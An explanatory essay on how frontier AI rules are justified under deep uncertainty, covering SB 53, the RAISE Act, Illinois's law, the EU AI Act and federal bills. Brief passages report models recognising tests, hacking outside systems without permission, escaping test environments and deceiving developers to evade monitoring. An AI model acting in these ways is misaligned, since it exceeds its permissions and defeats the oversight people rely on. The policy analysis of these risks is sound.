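# Robust planning or evidence-based rules for frontier AI regulation

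## Why frontier AI rules are written before their effects are known

Frontier AI regulation means the rules that governments aim at developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan an experiment, whereas older AI systems did one job each. Legislators are writing these rules before anyone can measure their effects, and two schools of thought disagree about how to do so. One holds that binding rules should follow credible evidence of harm. The other, which grew out of the study of long-range planning, favors rules that do acceptably well across many plausible futures, including ones that nobody expects.

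A regulator might have to decide today whether developers need official approval before they release a frontier model. American officials came close to this decision in 2026. *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reported that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess what the model could do (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over fears about their hacking ability. These interventions concerned particular models, whereas a standing approval requirement would commit the regulator to making the same judgement before every frontier release.

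That regulator does not know what the model can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that grew out of a 2023 intergovernmental summit, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or danger afterwards. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability. The regulator also does not know what people will do with the model. It remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in computer security, and how far the difficulty of obtaining materials still stops someone who has an AI's instructions for making a biological weapon. The developer may know more about some of this, but has commercial reasons to keep it private.

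The effects of a rule are just as hard to predict, because there is very little track record to consult. An approval step might catch the dangerous model, or it might mostly delay harmless ones. Developers might test more carefully, or they might launch first in another country. It is also unclear how many useful medical or scientific applications would arrive late.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

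Economists have long separated the kinds of ignorance in that list. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, proposed using "risk" only for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the rest.

Roulette is an example of risk in this sense. A European wheel has 37 pockets, so a bet on a single number wins one spin in 37 on average. The bet pays 35 to 1, so the player loses an average of 1/37 of the stake per spin, about 2.7 percent, and the casino can use that figure to plan its year. Someone opening a restaurant faces uncertainty. The owner can list what might happen (it thrives, barely survives or closes) but has no long series of identical restaurants from which to count how often each outcome occurs.

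Deep uncertainty is wider than either. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book from the research organisation RAND, set out methods for decisions of this kind, and later writers usually credit them with the definition. In the wording of RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

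- the models that describe how the main forces in a system relate to each other
- the probabilities to put on the key variables
- how to weigh and value the possible outcomes

A city deciding whether to enlarge its reservoirs can face all three. Climate scientists use different models of the region's future rainfall and cannot say with confidence how likely each projection is. Residents disagree about how much they would pay, or how much of a valley they would flood, to avoid a water shortage in the summer of 2060.

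The difference is easier to see with the table that formal decision theory starts from, as described in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018). The rows are the available actions, the columns are the possible states of the world, and each cell holds a consequence. The roulette player has the whole table and the odds for every column, while the restaurant owner has the table without the odds. Under deep uncertainty, people may not agree on which actions and states belong in the table, or on which consequences are good.

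Approval for frontier models fits this description rather well. Experts disagree about how a capability found in testing would lead to harm in the real world, and they assign very different probabilities to the worst outcomes. Even people who agree on every fact will weigh a six-month delay differently, depending on whether they care most about new medicines or about avoiding a small chance of catastrophe. But the description does not fit every question about AI. Legislators writing a rule on fake intimate images, for example, can start from documented cases of harm. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity robust, whereas the case for risks from future capabilities relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

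### Where evidence-based policy came from

The idea that policy should rest on credible findings about harms and what works against them came from medicine. In 1948, Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in which patients with tuberculosis of the lungs were randomly assigned to receive the drug or not. Four of the 55 treated patients died within six months, compared with 14 of the 52 who had bed rest alone. Because random assignment had made the groups broadly alike in other respects, doctors could attribute the difference to the drug.

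As medical trials multiplied, their results often conflicted. By the 1990s, when doctors had begun to speak of "evidence-based medicine", they needed a common way to judge the strength of a body of evidence. GRADE, a system that an international working group began developing in 2000, rates confidence in a finding on four levels, from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results or imprecise estimates, and can raise it, for example when an effect is very large. They rate the strength of a recommendation separately, so a panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence in a few situations, such as when the patient's life is at risk.

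Governments adopted the evidence-based approach in schooling, policing, welfare and many other areas. In the United States, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, in force since 2019, requires federal agencies to write plans for building evidence, make more of their data public and appoint an evaluation officer.

On this view, supporters of a proposed rule must credibly show that the harm it targets occurs or is likely to, and that the rule would reduce that harm enough to justify its drawbacks. In debates about AI, the first requirement is often limited to marginal risk, meaning the risk an AI system adds beyond what people could already do with existing technology such as a search engine.

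Medicine is an awkward model for evidence-based AI regulation. Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to prove that a drug works before they sell it, so a drug without that evidence stays off the market. When legislators wait for evidence before regulating AI, the product goes on sale without the rule. Both practices are "evidence-based", but drug law puts the burden of proof on the seller, while waiting puts it on those who want to regulate. Medicine's standard of proof is also hard to apply to AI rules, because a government can hardly run a randomised trial of an approval law on a handful of developers whose products reach most of the world at once.

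### The evidence dilemma

AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They add that it is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, so they concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability.

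Their own report illustrates the difficulty. It came out in February 2026 and drew on work published before December 2025. By that November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law for the Carnegie Endowment, described once-hypothetical risks as serious, documented concerns. Models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and had got into outside databases without permission.

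David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that societies face a similar "dilemma of control". A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time its effects are clear, industries, habits and laws have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood how cars would affect cities and the air, they had built their cities around them.

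In Collingridge's version, waiting allows harm in the meantime and also weakens the means of control. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, are an extreme case in frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall such a model once it is out, and that users can strip its safeguards more easily. The modern version adds that a bad rule can become entrenched too, which neither half of Collingridge's version covers. Agencies hire staff to enforce the rule, companies build departments to comply with it, and both then have reasons to keep it.

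Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct when they turn out wrong. This advice is much easier to follow when the technology being controlled changes slowly.

### The pace of capability growth

The most widely used measure of that speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR (2026) found in January that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's report on that work, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable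 Tasks* (2026), gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before the update and adds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

The gap between those two rates matters to lawmakers. Suppose a law takes eighteen months from first draft to first enforcement. If horizons double every seven months, the models it applies to by then will have horizons about six times as long as those its drafters knew. If they double every four months, the factor is about 23, which would turn a horizon of one day's work into roughly a month's. Even people who follow the field closely misjudge the pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) admitted in March that forecasts made in January had been too low.

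*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time therefore looks more reliable than the estimated horizons.

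The sharpest dissent also concerns the level of the horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's own tests also suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A regulator could accept both the trend and Naam's objection and still not know which tasks a model will be able to do in practice by the time a rule takes effect.

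Better measurement would help, but it gets more expensive as models become more capable. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR examined this inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explaining most of the gain. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration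 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with most of the evidence METR had found most informative redacted. Anthropic feared that this evidence would help competitors. Publishing it would not have settled the matter, since METR considered much of it open to several readings. Bengio and colleagues think that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. Regulators have to choose a rule without knowing which of these will happen.

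### Four positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what the regulator should do. Advocates of evidence-based policy would hold back binding limits until credible findings show that frontier models add a real harm and that the proposed limit reduces it. Others would legislate early, but mainly to produce evidence by making developers test, disclose and report. Singer and colleagues attribute this aim to California's law. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, represents a tradition of researchers who distrust policy built on predictions. They would look for a rule that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, then revise it as people learn. Orthodox decision theorists would have the regulator assign probabilities, even rough ones, to the possible outcomes and choose the rule with the best average result.

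## How current frontier AI laws and bills are justified

The four camps still disagree, but by December 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws on frontier AI. Members of Congress had also made three serious proposals for a national law, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft. The state laws are process rules, which govern how developers work and what they document. Several of the newer proposals are partly substantive rules, which limit what developers may build or release. The justifications have also changed. In 2025, California's legislators cited dangers they foresaw, while sponsors in Congress now cite things that have already gone wrong.

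### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois later copied most of it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. All three states' laws apply to any "frontier developer" that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and reserve the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

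*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them, applies safeguards and protects its models from theft. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of the transparency and reporting duties, though only from large developers.

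Nothing in this list sets a maximum acceptable level of risk. Each developer writes its own framework and the state punishes it for breaking that framework, so a lax framework is easier to comply with than a demanding one. A developer may also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people can already find in similar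 form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is a marginal-risk test, and a fairly demanding one for developers, because they cannot rely on the fact that a rival's model gives the same information.

SB 53 opens with legislative findings that are mostly about the need for information. The legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, and that the state needs prompt reports of incidents to respond to new dangers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* traces this emphasis to an expert report on frontier AI that California had published shortly before. The legislators also expressed "concern" that advanced models could pose catastrophic risks unless developers take "reasonable precaution". They wanted to spare smaller companies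 behind the frontier the cost of regulation, but conceded that those companies' models may later become dangerous and require a further law.

The information argument works only if the reports capture the events that matter, but the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four parts apply only after someone has died or been injured, or after a catastrophic risk has turned into harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. If a model broke into another company's systems without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it.

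New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached a similar result after amendment. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, appealed to foreseen harm, asking in TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* whether anyone would let automakers sell a car with no brakes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations" that lacked "adequate specificity".

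The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027. It drops the ban on release and repeats several of California's findings almost word for word. Gounardes's brakes analogy fits it less well, since a developer must now describe its safety measures in detail but doesn't need anyone to approve them. New York goes further than California in some respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, repeat violations can cost $3 million each, and large developers pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that administers the act.

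Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, bars financial ties between the two, and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

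The auditor judges whether the developer has complied and whether its internal controls are sound, not whether the model is safe. An auditor could therefore pass a company that faithfully follows a weak framework.

The Illinois bill has no findings section, so its justification has to come from its supporters. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, the sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, spoke of putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Governor JB Pritzker argued, according to the Daily Herald, that without rules a handful of companies would push the costs onto ordinary people, and that Congress had been unwilling to act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three states may well set national policy anyway, partly because developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate.

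### Europe's duties for models with systemic risk

The European Union had designed its AI Act largely around products. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU scrambled to modify the draft when generative models arrived. The resulting duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue.

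Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in any of the three states.

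Article 55 does not set an acceptable level of risk either. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories themselves decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, and commit to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This commitment is closer to a substantive rule than anything in SB 53.

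European lawmakers justified the Act partly by the single market, since 27 different national laws would make it harder to sell AI across borders. The recitals on systemic risk refer to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, including major accidents and easier access to weapons. The Code goes further and invokes the precautionary principle by name for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the scientific data, which is stronger language than California's "reasonable precaution."

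### The proposals before Congress

In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the AI policy newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ on who tests models and whether developers need permission to release them.

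Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which Representative Jay Obernolte led with Trahan in July, scaled its requirements to the size of the developer. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its backers said it would protect against catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules, maintain American leadership and end the patchwork of state laws. That version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Trahan's revision lets stronger state laws stand, so the argument that the bill would create one national standard no longer applies.

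Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is the standing requirement that the regulator in the previous section was considering. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Some weeks before introducing the bill, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* mainly that developers were already losing control of AI agents and that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves, with bad results.

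The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. The bill, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They object mainly to the timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, which they consider a very long wait at the current pace of progress.

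*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives the sponsors' reasons for the legislation. Jacobs said that no industry gets to police itself, and that AI companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer cited recent incidents and expert warnings. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said that developers should be able to show they have done their homework before a wide release. This would move some of the burden of proof onto developers, as drug law does with drug makers.

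Anthropic's draft would leave more of that burden with the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the leaked text, under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Registered evaluators, whom developers could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The draft would also override some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

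The state laws use these numbers to define which risks a developer must assess and describe. Anthropic's draft borrows them to define when the government may act, and its requirement that a harm be "imminent" makes the standard harder to meet. Tests before release predict real danger poorly, so officials might be unable to show that a harm was imminent until people were already using the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

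### How well the reasons fit the rules

| Rule | Type | Main stated reason | What would have to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Process | Need for information; foreseen harm | Developers notice dangers and report them honestly, and officials can act on what they learn |
| New York, RAISE Act | Process | Need for information; foreseen harm | The same, and the new office has the expertise to use the reports |
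| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Process, with outside audit | Foreseen harm; verification of companies' claims | Following a company's own framework makes its models safer, and enough competent auditors exist |
| EU duties and Code of Practice | Mostly process, with power to restrict or recall | Foreseen harm; precaution; a single market | Evaluations reveal systemic risks, and companies set their limits in good faith |
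| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Process, with power to block | Catastrophic risk; clear rules and US leadership (July version) | Independent evaluators find dangers early enough for the government to use its power |
| MONITOR Act | Substantive | Observed loss of control; failure of self-regulation | Tests separate dangerous models from harmless ones without long delays |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Substantive | Observed incidents; expert warnings | Government evaluators keep up with developers, and the worst risks arrive after the rules do |
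| Anthropic's draft | Process, with narrow power to block | "Sensible policies" already in the company's framework | Officials can show that a danger is imminent before it causes harm |

Advocates of evidence-based policy should find observed harm the most persuasive justification, and it appears mainly in the federal debate of late 2026. The incidents that Jacobs and Schiff cite are real, but nobody has reported one that came near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Treating them as early signs of something much worse involves a forecast, though one better supported by evidence than any California's legislators could make in 2025. The incidents also support some remedies better than others. A model's escape during a test strengthens the case for secure testing, but a law that only requires more tests before release would not have prevented the escape.

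Legislators justified all of the enacted laws by the harm they foresaw. That harm gave them a reason to act before a disaster, but it does not help them choose a rule. Fear of an AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could support a reporting duty, a licence or a limit on the growth of capabilities. Invoking precaution does not settle the choice either, because a measure that delays a dangerous model may also delay one that helps defenders.

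Of the justifications for these laws, the need for information best fits the rules it is used to support, because a reporting duty can produce useful information even if the danger turns out to be small. But all three states exempt incident reports from public records law and publish only anonymised summaries once a year, so outside researchers will learn much less than officials do.

Concerns about cost and competitiveness divide supporters of these rules from people who want lighter regulation. California legislators used cost to decide whom to exempt from SB 53, while opponents used it to argue against the bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups as opposed unless the bill was amended. Anthropic supported it. According to CSIS,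 the federal government actively opposed state rules on frontier AI because it feared they would discourage development.

Advocates of light-touch regulation argue that compliance costs are certain and fall on a young industry, while the benefits are speculative, and that courts can already punish fraud, negligence and computer crime. This argument is reasonable against broad licensing but weaker against SB 53, which mainly requires large companies to write down and publish practices that most of them had already adopted. It also depends on cost estimates, which are almost as scarce as estimates of harm.

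### Estimates of what the rules will do

California's statute, the operative articles of New York's act and the Illinois bill contain no robustness test, which would check how a rule performs across many different futures. They also contain no numerical estimate of the harm the rule would prevent or the cost it would impose. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion define which risks count and are not predictions. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act outline gives no estimate either.

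Lawmakers seldom include a cost-benefit analysis in a statute. American presidents have for decades required federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, but that requirement does not bind Congress or state legislatures. Someone may have made an estimate that the statute leaves out, but a reader cannot tell from the law how much benefit lawmakers expected, or which assumptions would have to prove false for them to change their minds.

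The European Commission published an impact assessment with its first draft of the AI Act in 2021. The assessment compared several options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI systems. For "high-risk" systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as hiring, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4 percent of its value. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The EU has since postponed the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

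A regulator can learn very little about frontier models from those figures. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk after the Commission had finished its assessment, so the Commission did not estimate what those duties would cost or how much harm they would prevent. Even for high-risk systems, the Commission described the benefits to safety and fundamental rights mostly in words.

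## The case for tying AI rules to evidence

Supporters of evidence-based policy think that lawmakers who cannot estimate what a rule will do should be slow to make it binding. Their argument has four steps:

1. Binding rules have costs even if the danger behind them never existed. Companies pay to comply, useful products arrive late or not at all, and people lose some freedom to build and publish.
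2. People can imagine far more dangers than any government could regulate against, so it is not enough that a harm is conceivable or would be terrible.
3. The more a rule commits a society to, the stronger the evidence its supporters need, both about the harm and about the remedy.
4. Until they can show this, governments should rely on existing law and lighter measures, and work on getting the evidence.

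On this view, a power to stop a release needs much stronger evidence than a duty to publish a safety policy, because it could keep a useful product from millions of people and would be harder to undo. A duty to publish imposes little burden and is easy to repeal.

### From the SB 1047 veto to the journal Science

This argument took shape in 2024, during the debate over California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee them. In August, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, asked the bill's author to set it aside for further study. In her letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she objected that developers would have to follow guidance and tests that did not exist yet,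 so nobody could say whether compliance would make the public safer. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also expected developers to stop releasing open models if they were liable for what other people did with them.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that training cost was a poor guide to danger because small specialised models might be as harmful as large ones. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which would cover where capabilities are heading as well as harm already done. He also agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he was working with the computer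 scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers on that analysis. This work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind SB 53's emphasis on information, which recommended obligations in proportion to risk.

Five days before the veto, Li and 16 other academics had published the best-known statement of the position, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that the evidence behind "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard, because passing major legislation without clearly understanding the risks might do more harm than good. They also expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future, and wanted early warning systems as soon as possible.

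Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took a harder line that December in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understood the marginal risks of AI, and that discussion of those risks still rested on hypotheticals. He gave two examples of false alarms. Many people had thought OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models had since had little effect on security threats, and deepfakes had not swung the 2024 presidential election. Casado told Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist he "clearly" had a bias.

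His description of the evidence is harder to defend now than it was in 2024, because Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on AI and cybersecurity robust. Andreessen Horowitz still restated the position in January 2026, in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, a podcast episode with Casado. The firm would apply existing criminal, civil rights and consumer protection law to people who use AI to do harm, and would add new laws only where they clearly define a marginal risk.

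The 17 academics took a different approach in July 2025, when they all signed a longer article in Science with three others, including Scott Singer of the Carnegie study of California's law. They still called for credible evidence, but said much more about how governments should obtain it.

### Marginal risk as a test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the marginal-risk test for models that anyone can download. Suppose researchers ask 100 people without scientific training to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. With a search engine, 10 produce a workable plan, and with an AI model 13 do. Reporting that 13 percent of novices succeed with AI would be true but misleading, because the model adds only 3 percentage points. Whether 3 points is too many depends on how bad the harm would be, which the test does not measure.

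Researchers often did not compare the risks of open models with what people could already do using existing technology. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. In six of the seven, the studies gave no persuasive evidence that open models added risk, in part because they lacked this comparison.

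The result also depends on what researchers compare the model with. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use various baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. Suppose four more models follow the one in the example, and each lets three more people succeed than the last. A regulator who compares each model with its predecessor will see an increase of 3 points every time and may approve them all. By the fifth model, 25 people succeed, compared with 10 using a search engine. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against this slippery slope. A fixed baseline avoids it, which is a good reason for SB 53 to disregard what other foundation models already reveal.

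Casado defines marginal risk more narrowly, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy, and gives the first internet worms as an example. A model that doubled ordinary fraud would add a large marginal risk in the academics' sense but perhaps none in Casado's. People who agree that rules should target marginal risk can therefore still disagree about many bills.

### What the academics recommend

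The article in Science asks governments to do a good deal before the evidence is in:

- Encourage developers to test models before release, with help from trusted outsiders. Both should disclose the conditions, such as who paid the testers, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish bad results.
- Require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials.
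- Monitor harm after release, with a reporting system like the one for cybersecurity incidents.
- Protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Many developers' terms of service forbid the methods these researchers need, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards.
- Give priority to defences that already have good evidence behind them. Tighter checks on suppliers of biological materials and more secure software would reduce harm even if AI turned out to add little.
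- Agree in advance on if-then protocols, which pair a possible finding with a response.

People who disagree about when or whether a dangerous capability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. In 2024 the newsletter Transformer gave an example from Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of such conditional commitments. If a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, its developer could release it only after making sure that even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. SB 1047 would have required developers to write commitments of this kind and keep to them. Some of the bill's critics therefore wanted something quite close to it, and the dispute was partly about liability, which models to cover and whether adequate tests existed.

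The Science group also warned that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. Tobacco companies exploited inconclusive studies to delay policy on smoking, and fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change despite their internal forecasts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2025, makes a similar charge about AI, but that charge poorly describes what the Science group recommends.

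A more serious weakness is that the academics never define their high standard. They observe that health policy generally relies on randomised trials or observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts, but they do not say which approach AI policy should follow. A senator could not learn from either text whether the incidents of 2026 are enough to justify the MONITOR Act's approval requirement.

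### Why not use the probability of catastrophe?

Arvind Narayanan, who signed both the essay and the Science article, and Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton, argue that governments should not weigh experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe against the cost of a rule, even when direct evidence is missing. They explain why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology.

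A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by calculating it from a reliable theory. Astronomers combine the two methods for asteroids, using the frequency of small impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events, and there is no reliable theory for calculating its probability. Estimates therefore rely on personal judgement, and they differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the specialist forecasters gave figures close to zero.

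Track records do not show who is right, because exaggerating the probability of rare events barely changes a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one forecast in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Under a standard scoring rule, they would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead. The second forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000 and still have an excellent record.

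These errors matter because even a 1 percent chance of losing billions of lives could justify halting AI development, so the decision may depend on an estimate that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They don't object to forecasts of nearer milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, for which forecasters can build a track record.

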